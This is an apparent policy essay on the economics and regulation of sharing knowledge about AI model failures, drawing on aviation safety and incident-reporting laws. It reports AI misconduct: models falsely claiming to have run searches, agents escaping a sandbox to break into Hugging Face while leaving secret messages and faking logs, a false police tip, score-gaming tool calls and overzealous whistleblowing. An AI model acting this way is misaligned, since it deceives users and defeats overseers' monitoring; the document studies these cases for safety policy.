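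A rival can see refusals by sending a harmful request and watching the model decline. A failure that the developer has already removed leaves much less evidence. Suppose OpenAI cut the share of answers in which its model pretends to have run a search from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A rival that copied 100,000 answers would get about 10 bad examples instead of 1,000, so it would benefit from the fix without knowing about it. If the rival's own later training brought the problem back, it would have no test to catch it and no record of what had worked.

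Distillation could even create this fault. When a teacher model looks something up and then says so, the rival may see only that statement, not the search. A student model trained on enough of these statements could learn to claim it has run searches when it hasn't. The experiments above mostly measured refusals and harmful content, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### Finding failures from outside

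Outsiders can also look for failures directly. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a testing program that anyone can use. One AI model plays the user and simulates the tested model's tools, and another scores the resulting conversations. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models from several developers, using 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report an employer even when the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

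Anthropic released Bloom two months later. The tester names a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios to measure how often it appears. Anthropic published results for four behaviours across 16 models. Both tools need computing power but not users, so an entrant can run them as easily as an incumbent. Like other red teaming, though, they cannot measure how often a failure happens in real use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also each run their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it had expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often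 but made more mistakes.

An exchange like this lets a firm apply lessons from its own failures to a rival's model without sharing any user's conversations. It works best between firms that can teach each other something, so it may leave out new entrants.

Government evaluators have found flaws that developers missed. In September 2025, OpenAI said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the model could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards.

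These evaluators look mainly for security holes and dangerous misuse, not everyday dishonesty. They report to the developer first, and often to no one else. Their work makes the tested models safer, but it can widen the knowledge gap between large firms that governments choose to test and small firms that they don't.

System cards and published methods spread knowledge more widely, but only what developers choose to release. The catalogue of agent misbehaviour described earlier, which draws mostly on Anthropic's system cards, is a useful list of things to test for but a poor guide to which firm's agents behave worst, because it omits developers that publish nothing.

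Outsiders can study users' public posts and other traces on the open internet without the developer's consent. They found the agents' messages on the German wiki this way. Researchers who collect such material learn about failures that are visible and strange enough to share, which the pretended searches were not.

### What spreads and what stays inside

The leader's knowledge spreads at very different speeds.

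| What the leader knows | How a rival can learn it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| How to answer common requests well | Distillation, paid comparisons, synthetic data | Within months |
| That a kind of failure exists | System cards, audits, users' posts | Within months, if somebody notices it and publishes |
| How to test for a failure | Published methods and free auditing tools | Soon after publication |
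| How often a failure happens in real use | Rough estimates from public conversations | Quickly for ordinary chat, poorly for agents |
| Which remedies worked and which did not | Former employees, occasional papers | Unpredictably, and often never |
| How agents fail during long jobs for customers | Its own customers | Only as it wins similar work |

The four cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 dated from June, so a rival that relied on such reports would have waited about four months, which is roughly how long a leading model stays in the lead. The reports are still useful if later models fail in the same way, as happened with pretended searches.

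Records of failed remedies are probably the hardest for rivals to obtain. A developer that tries five ways to stop an unwanted behavior in its model may publish the one that worked, while a rival with a slightly different model might need to know why the other four failed. The rival can't learn about those attempts from the model's outputs. Employees who worked on them may remember them, but their contracts may forbid them to tell a new employer. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories shared their research on model design quite freely before ChatGPT, and that competition has since made them more secretive.

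The leading firm doesn't have exclusive access to all records of long jobs, because the customer often has a copy. A business that has used an incumbent's agent for a year knows where the agent cut corners, and may have the files, messages and corrections that prove it. The business can share this evidence with an entrant if it switches. The entrant would still lack the incumbent model's private reasoning and whatever the incumbent had learned by comparing thousands of such customers.

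## Whether sharing knowledge of failures leaves everyone better off

A leading developer could share everything it knows about misbehaviour, including which remedies failed, and still have all of that knowledge. Knowledge of failed remedies is among the hardest things for a rival to obtain. Whether the leader should share depends on what it would lose by doing so and on how firms would behave if they expected others to share.

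### The case for sharing

Economists call information non-rival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, write the amount of useful data a firm has as

D = αxY + (1 − α)x̃NY

where Y is the data that each of N equal firms generates. The firm uses a share x of its own data and receives a share x̃ of everyone else's, and α is the weight of its own data relative to the rest. Suppose there are ten firms, α is a half, and each firm uses all its own data. If nobody shares, D is 0.5Y. If every firm shares just a tenth of its data with the others, D doubles.

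A firm may still hoard its data for fear that a rival will use the data to replace it. Jones and Tonetti find that this hoarding can leave society worse off, because many firms could have used the same data at once.

Firms would gain more from pooling knowledge of failures the more similarly their systems fail. In the earlier example, where the number of known kinds of failure grows with the square root of use, a firm with 10 million conversations knows of about 180 kinds. If ten such firms had systems that failed in the same ways, each would know of about 560 kinds after pooling. If the systems had no faults in common, no firm would learn anything about its own system from the others.

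Sharing also means that each firm doesn't have to discover the same fault through failures that affect its own users. Suppose ten firms' systems have the same fault, and each firm notices one in 200 of its system's failures. On average, each system will fail 200 times before its developer notices, for a total of 2,000 failures. If the first firm to notice told the others, and they could all fix the fault immediately, the average total would be 200.

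The same argument applies to failed remedies. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Akcigit and Liu showing that knowledge of dead ends in research is valuable to society, and that firms waste effort repeating one another's mistakes when they don't share that knowledge.

A firm's failures can also harm people who never chose its product. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company, Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the investigations that followed were voluntary and limited but produced concrete lessons for building safer systems. A developer that learned those lessons early could protect outsiders from its own agents. The leading developers accept the general point. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that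 managing serious risks requires getting usable information to the right people in time.

### When an entrant waits for the data

The main economic objection is that firms may compete less hard if they expect to receive a rival's data. Hagiu and Wright add data sharing to the model described earlier, in which an entrant sells below cost to win customers and learn from them. In the new version, the incumbent has learned all it can, and in each period it must hand its data to the entrant with probability λ.

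An entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to subsidise customers now. To win before the handover, it therefore needs a larger edge in stand-alone value. The earlier formula gives the size of that edge if δ is replaced with δ(1 − λ). In the linear example, the required edge is 0.19 without sharing and rises to 1 if the handover is certain after one period, because the entrant then has no reason to subsidise customers.

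The table applies Hagiu and Wright's model to that example, with a δ of 0.9 and an entrant that starts with no data. It shows customers' total gain or loss from a sharing policy, with later periods discounted. One unit is the value customers get in one period from everything the incumbent has learned.

| Entrant's edge | Certain handover after one period | 10% chance of a handover each period |
|---|---|---|
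| 0 | +9.0 | +4.7 |
| 0.1 | +7.8 | +4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Customers gain most from data sharing when the entrant's product is no better than the incumbent's. Such an entrant puts little pressure on the incumbent's prices without the data, but competes as an equal with it. Customers lose when the entrant's edge is in a middle range, large enough for it to compete hard without the data but too small for it to win immediately if it expects to receive the data. For example, an entrant with an edge of 0.2 would sell at 0.8 below cost in the first period if it didn't expect the data. If it does expect the data, it doesn't offer that discount, and customers lose the 0.8. Above the middle range, the entrant wins immediately whether or not the data is shared.

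When the entrant's edge is 0.2, customers lose more in the last column because the entrant may hold back for many periods while it waits for the data. When its edge is 0.5, customers lose only if the handover is certain. If the chance of getting the data is 10% each period, an entrant needs an edge of only 0.33 to win at once, so one with an edge of 0.5 doesn't wait. A prompt handover is therefore better for customers when the entrant's edge is small, but can be worse when it is larger.

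In Hagiu and Wright's model, sharing never lowers total welfare, which counts firms' profits as well as customers' gains. Welfare rises whenever sharing gives the entrant a chance to win, because the better product then comes with everything the incumbent had learned. In the middle range, customers' losses go to the firms as profit.

This objection is much weaker for knowledge of failures than for commercial data. An entrant wants users for their money and for what they teach it about capability, so it is very unlikely to stop competing for them because it has been promised knowledge of failures. The effect is also smaller when customers will pay less for the learning. If they would pay only a fifth of its value, as in the earlier example about alignment, every gain and loss in the table falls to a fifth, and so do the edges at which they occur. Where products are free, the entrant has no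 price subsidy to withdraw.

Hagiu and Wright also leave out harm to people who are not customers. If a shared warning stops an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits whatever happens to the agent's price. This strengthens the case for sharing knowledge of failures, but not for sharing data that only improves the product.

### Free-riding on other firms' work

A firm might also spend less on finding failures if it could rely on others to find them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied this problem for two firms that each want to avoid a security breach. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is

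1 / ((1 + x)(1 + y))

where x is what the firm spends on security and y is the part of its partner's spending from which it benefits. Suppose both amounts are in millions of dollars and a breach would cost either firm $100 million.

| | Spending by each firm | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $9 million | 10% | $19 million |
| Each must share three quarters of what it learns | $4 million | 5% | $9 million |
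| The same, with the best joint level of spending | $5.3 million | 3.2% | $8.5 million |

The firms do free-ride here. Each cuts its spending by more than half, and both would be better off if they spent a little more. But free-riding costs them $0.5 million each, while sharing saves them $10 million. In another of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own spending so far that a breach becomes slightly more likely. Its total cost still falls, as it always does in their model when an outside body can enforce sharing at no cost.

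If the firms can choose how much to share, both share nothing. The knowledge a firm shares helps only its partner, which then spends less on security and has less to share in return. The outcome is then the one in the first row of the table.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached nearly the opposite result by considering how customers react. In their model, better security attracts buyers, and some of the extra confidence benefits the whole industry. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. The benefits are greater for larger firms and when products are close substitutes, as many AI models are. However, firms gain partly because sharing softens price competition, so some of their gain may come from customers paying higher prices.

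Which model fits AI better probably depends on whether customers find out about the failure. A break-in by an agent makes the news and may put buyers off every firm's agents, so competitors have a common interest in preventing the next one. Few customers will hear that an agent pretended to run a search. A firm would gain little by helping its rivals prevent that kind of failure, which is closer to the case that Gordon and colleagues describe.

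Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for its partner's losses, minus a fixed amount equal to what those losses would be if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm would then treat the other's breaches as its own. For AI, this might work after a theft or a break-in, where someone can estimate the damage. It would be very hard to apply to thousands of small deceptions that the victims never noticed.

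### Reasons not to look

A duty to disclose failures can discourage a firm from looking for them. Suppose a search costs k and has a probability q of finding a failure. Fixing the failure is worth v to the firm, and disclosing it costs r in lost sales and lawsuits. The search pays only if

q(v − r) > k

so a firm that expects disclosure to cost more than the fix is worth won't search even if searching is free. The risk is greatest for failures that users cannot see, because nobody else is likely to reveal them.

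The firm that looks hardest for failures may appear to have the worst systems. A casual reader of the incident catalogue could get that impression of Anthropic, because the catalogue is drawn mostly from Anthropic's own reports.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* describes similar worries among firms hit by cyberattacks. They fear for their sales and share price, don't want to help competitors, and worry about breaking privacy or antitrust law. Fear of liability is reasonable, because a written account of a failure could help a claimant prove that the developer knew about it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it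 back in stages if they take part in good faith.

Competition law seems a smaller obstacle to sharing knowledge of failures than to sharing most other information between rivals, because an account of how a model came to lie about its tools need not mention prices, customers or release dates. But Gal-Or and Ghose's finding about softer price competition gives authorities a reason to check what else firms discuss when they meet, and a report on an unreleased model could reveal a firm's plans to its competitors.

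### Five things a firm could share

Most of these objections apply strongly to some kinds of information and hardly at all to others. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| What the firm shares | Benefit to others | Privacy cost | Help to a rival's capability | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversations and logs | Modest for chat, high for agents | High | High | Moderate, since they include attacks that worked |
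| Failure rates | Modest for developers, higher for customers | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Descriptions of failures | High if nobody else has noticed the failure | Low if staff leave out users' details | Low | Low for dishonesty, high for ways round safeguards |
| Test sets | High | Low if staff invent the cases | Low to moderate | High if they contain working attacks |
| Corrective methods, including those that failed | High if they work on other models | Very low | Moderate | Low to moderate |

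Sharing raw conversations offers the worst trade-off. Public chats already give fairly good forecasts of misbehaviour, so an incumbent's chats would add little to an entrant's forecasts. They would greatly help the entrant with capability, though, as users' requests in WildChat helped the small Llama model. They would also expose people's private lives, since someone who asks for advice about an illness and a lawsuit may be easy to identify even after the firm has deleted their name. Logs of agents' work would be more useful to an entrant, but they contain customers' code and documents.

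To stop firms from hoarding data, Jones and Tonetti propose letting consumers own their data and sell it to several firms, weighing the price against their privacy. This could work for a business that keeps logs of its AI agents and knows where they cut corners. It would work less well for consumers, because someone who doesn't realize that an AI only pretended to search doesn't know that the conversation is worth selling.

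Figures on failures are easy to share but can mislead. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives an example from four airports that tracked how close aircraft came to each other on the ground during one month. Atlanta had 21 cases in which two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision, while Memphis had five. But Atlanta had far more traffic, and its rate was about 8 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with about 30 in Memphis. AI developers would face a further problem, because a firm that was better at detecting failures would report a higher rate. Their figures would be comparable only if they used the same grader on similar conversations.

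A description of a failure may be more useful than a large amount of data. Outsiders could have used public conversations to measure how often GPT-5.1 pretended to search, if they had known to look for it. A single sentence from OpenAI is enough to tell them, and it reveals nothing about any user and does little to improve a rival's model. A description of how to get round a safeguard is riskier to share, because attackers can use it too.

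Test sets let others check whether a model has a fault and whether a remedy has worked. A shared test for sycophancy might have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a developer can train its model on the test, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then pass without behaving any better elsewhere. A secret portion of the test, run by an outside body, would reduce this problem.

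Methods for correcting a model's behavior are the hardest to separate from capability. Cursor's coding model had been making broken tool calls to avoid a bad score, and when Cursor stopped this, the model became both more honest and more useful. A developer may reasonably see such a fix as part of its product. It has less to lose by sharing the fixes that failed, which could save other firms months of work, though it would also save rivals money.

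The sharing agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members covers exploitable flaws, threats to the models and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It does not appear to cover everyday dishonesty by models, which is safer to describe publicly.

### How airlines learn from one another's failures

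Aviation offers the best-known example of what can happen when one firm keeps a warning to itself. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place, and the plane hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

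The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by funding a reporting system and asking NASA to run it, since NASA had no power to punish anyone. The system began in April 1976 and is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million reports, mostly from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

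NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the system protects people who report. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and may telephone the reporter for details. Staff then remove anything that could identify the person, and destroy the original. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it will impose no fine or suspension, provided the person

- broke the rule by accident,
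- sent the report within ten days,
- had no other violation in the past five years, and
- was not involved in a crime, an accident or a case that showed them to be unfit for the job.

This largely removes the cost of disclosure, which was r in the formula above. It also gives people a reason to report quickly.

NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on them, but organisations often do. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. The reports also contributed to larger changes, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

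Statistical evidence suggests that airlines learn from each other. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed the records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. An airline's safety improved after its own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. The data do not show how much of this improvement came from confidential reports, since a crash also leads to a public investigation and wide news coverage.

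Airlines learned less from near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, such as a fire or ice on the wings, but not after those that seemed harmless, such as false alarms, faulty cockpit displays and an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have stopped (*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*, 2016).

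When a model claims to have run a search that it didn't run but still gives the right answer, the failure is a near miss that looks harmless. Users don't complain about it, and a busy safety team has more alarming cases to deal with. But the same habit could do serious damage when a user asks about a drug dose. If AI developers behave like airlines, they will learn from one another's break-ins and neglect one another's small lies, and a sharing scheme that covers only serious incidents would reinforce that bias.

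Some airlines also learn more from others than the rest do. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and divided them by the variety of aircraft they flew. As the whole industry gained experience, accidents and incidents became less frequent among airlines with varied fleets, but not among specialists with few types of aircraft. Specialists learned mainly from their own accidents, and learned more when those had a variety of causes. The study's measure of industry experience also reflects general improvements in technology, so the result is only suggestive.

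If the same holds for AI, sharing knowledge of failures might help large developers with many products more than a small entrant with one. A firm that sells chatbots, coding agents and customer-service tools could use almost any report, while a firm that makes only a payroll agent could ignore most of them. Sharing would then make systems safer without doing much to narrow the gap between incumbents and entrants.

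A firm can also receive information without acting on it. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways had recommended a change to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had not made the change.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA's system depends on people knowing that something went wrong, as a pilot does who descends too early and sees the mountain. An AI user who receives a false account of a search sees nothing unusual. Even pilots report some errors more readily than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European pilots and found that confidentiality helped, but opportunities to learn were especially lacking when the cause was a pilot's poor decision. In AI, most reports would have to come from developers' logs and staff,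 so a confidential channel for employees might be more useful than one for users.

Airlines also have more in common than AI developers do. TWA's pilots flew the same approach to the same airport as United's, so United's warning would have applied to them exactly. Two AI models may share a fault because their developers use similar training methods, or they may have different faults. A remedy that works on one may fail on the other, whereas a corrected chart helps every pilot who reads it. Reports of AI failures also go out of date sooner, because developers replace their models every few months, while the terrain around an airport rarely changes.

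The risk of misuse is another difference. Criminals can exploit a report about a model's safeguards, while hardly anyone can exploit one about a confusing taxiway, so cybersecurity is a better comparison in this respect. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a US centre that collects reports of software flaws. In one, a security company cut ties with CERT, saying that the centre had passed the company's findings to potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. A central store of ways to defeat AI safeguards would also be a target for hackers.

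Granting immunity to a company also concedes much more than granting it to a pilot. The FAA gives up a fine or a suspension for one person's honest mistake, and pilots already have a strong reason to avoid crashing. An AI developer can profit from releasing a model too early while other people suffer the consequences. A safe harbour that covered the harm itself would weaken the developer's reason to be careful. One that only stopped courts and regulators from using the report as evidence would leave the developer liable for any damage that others could prove independently. But if only the developer's logs can reveal a failure, even this narrower protection could amount to full immunity.

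## Rules and agreements for sharing

Most current rules on AI failures require developers to report them to a government. The rules do much less to inform other developers, who could then check their own systems for the same fault.

### Who has to tell whom

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | What triggers it | How fast | Do other developers get the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only through anonymised annual figures, from 2027 |
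| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers tell the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers tell the EU's AI Office | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not routinely |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, signed in 2025 | Members tell one another | Exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No announced deadline | Members only |
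| OpenAI's disclosure policy, since September 2026 | OpenAI tells the public | Staff decide that a case of misalignment merits disclosure | Six or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Yes |
| US task force's process, begun in October 2026 | Developers tell federal officials | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | "Immediately" | Not settled |

California's duty is narrower than its name for these events, "critical safety incidents", suggests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

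- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

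Only the last kind can count when nobody has been harmed. In 2025, amendments to an earlier draft limited some of the categories to events that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The duty applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for breaching it. Many entrants are outside the law's scope. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the computing threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

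Each report to California must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Another developer could use that kind of description, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention other developers. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information and no trade secrets. A rival would learn very little about what to test for from a count of incidents.

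New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) counts the act and an Illinois law among the frameworks that SB 53 has inspired.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also send the AI Office a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

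The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of the six under which developers report directly to one another. Its members, who include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it in March 2025. It makes sharing easier but does not require it, and firms outside the Forum receive the shared information only if a member also publishes it.

OpenAI's policy reaches the widest audience. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders, but OpenAI still decides what to publish. Security or legal obligations can delay the details.

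The federal process is the newest. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in early October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

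Those practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls or human oversight. The incident doesn't have to harm outsiders. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies invite reports of both. They also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

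SB 53 could give federal practices like these some legal force. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least roughly equivalent. A developer that chose this route and fell short of the federal standard would break California law. But California might receive no reports from developers that chose this route, because the federal standard need not require them to report to the state.

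The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, as California's does. Such a deadline does not encourage developers to look harder for failures, and it slightly discourages them from doing so.

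### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these rules apply in a serious case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own testing until days later.

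Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The official was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception, is harder to rule out. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. Even without the exclusion, California would have had to decide that the deception showed a materially greater risk of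 catastrophe. The investigators published their findings in late August, after the official had spoken.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

Other developers learned about the break-in only through voluntary disclosures. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, OpenAI explained its part within days, and the outside investigators added detail in August. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A rival could therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about which precautions had failed.

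Neither the policy OpenAI adopted in September nor the federal practices of October would have guaranteed a faster or fuller account. The breach would very probably count as a control incident, but the federal practices are voluntary. OpenAI's policy puts cases involving another company on the slowest track, so there may be no fixed deadline for reporting the most serious failures. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would have allowed OpenAI to warn Google or Anthropic, but Hugging Face, the company that most needed the warning, is not a member.

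It is also hard to tell whether developers obey the existing rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general has since begun investigating the breach. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve.

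### Proposals to close the gaps

GovAI's brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations. The table applies each to the breach.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California could not have ruled out a report merely because nobody was hurt |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | It would not have mattered that the breach began in a test |
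| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have asked what OpenAI knew in May |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose models had broken in |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could have relied on finding records from the whole period |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting the irregular activity |
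| Require plans to fix failures, check on them, and share the lessons across the industry | Other developers would have received the findings as a matter of course |

Only the last recommendation would get the lesson to rivals, but it depends on most of the others. Officials can't tell rivals about a failure unless someone is required to report it, and they can't explain it unless it has been investigated properly.

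Critics of broad reporting duties reasonably object that incidents are hard to define. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022 and, four years later, still had no settled definition of an incident that firms must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiment by basing rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. Since July, however, the demonstrated risks have included an agent breaking into another company.

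A duty to report near misses could also overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. If GPT-5.4's rate of lying about its tools held across all of ChatGPT's messages, OpenAI would have to report about five million cases a day. A rule could avoid this by requiring one report for each new kind of failure, with an update if that failure became much more common or more harmful. The burden would be light, because OpenAI knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT's traffic across several releases. Such a rule would also have covered the pretended searches, which none of the current laws covers.

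At a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme, modelled on aviation, for countries to exchange reports of AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Countries that joined would agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it. They would consider a wider system only after learning what worked.

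Wong's most useful suggestion is to let businesses and governments that use these models report serious failures and near misses directly. Most knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers, but customers see these incidents too. With direct reporting, the flow of information would depend less on the developer's willingness to look for problems. Wong wants lessons to reach companies as well as countries, but the proposed pilot begins with exchanges between governments, so somebody would still have to pass the lessons on to companies.

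### A standards body run by the leading firms

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers are not yet clear.

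The firms are modelling the planned AI body on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is also a private organisation, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. The AI body would have no such supervisor. The firms originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

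The body's membership is undecided. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models will be shut out of writing the standards.

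Such a body could still spread knowledge. Common definitions would make failure rates easier to compare, and a published test for pretended searches would help every developer that ran it. Certified auditors might help even more, because an auditor who has seen one firm struggle with a fault can look for it at the next without revealing where the idea came from. Their confidentiality terms would determine whether they could use their experience this way.

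If the body had the power to make its members report to one another, it could also overcome the reluctance to share that Gordon and colleagues' model predicts. Without that power, each firm might still wait for the others to share first.

But the members would have good commercial reasons to keep the most useful details, such as failed remedies, from competitors outside the body. They also learn more from one another than from small developers, so they would lose little by excluding them. Even published standards could favour the members, because small firms can less easily afford audits. Most likely, tests and definitions would spread widely while detailed accounts of failures stayed among the members. The three firms could avoid this by committing to warn non-members at the same time as members, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

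NASA's reporting system for pilots was easier to trust because no airline ran it. An AI body that wanted similar trust could let an outside organisation receive the reports and decide which to publish.

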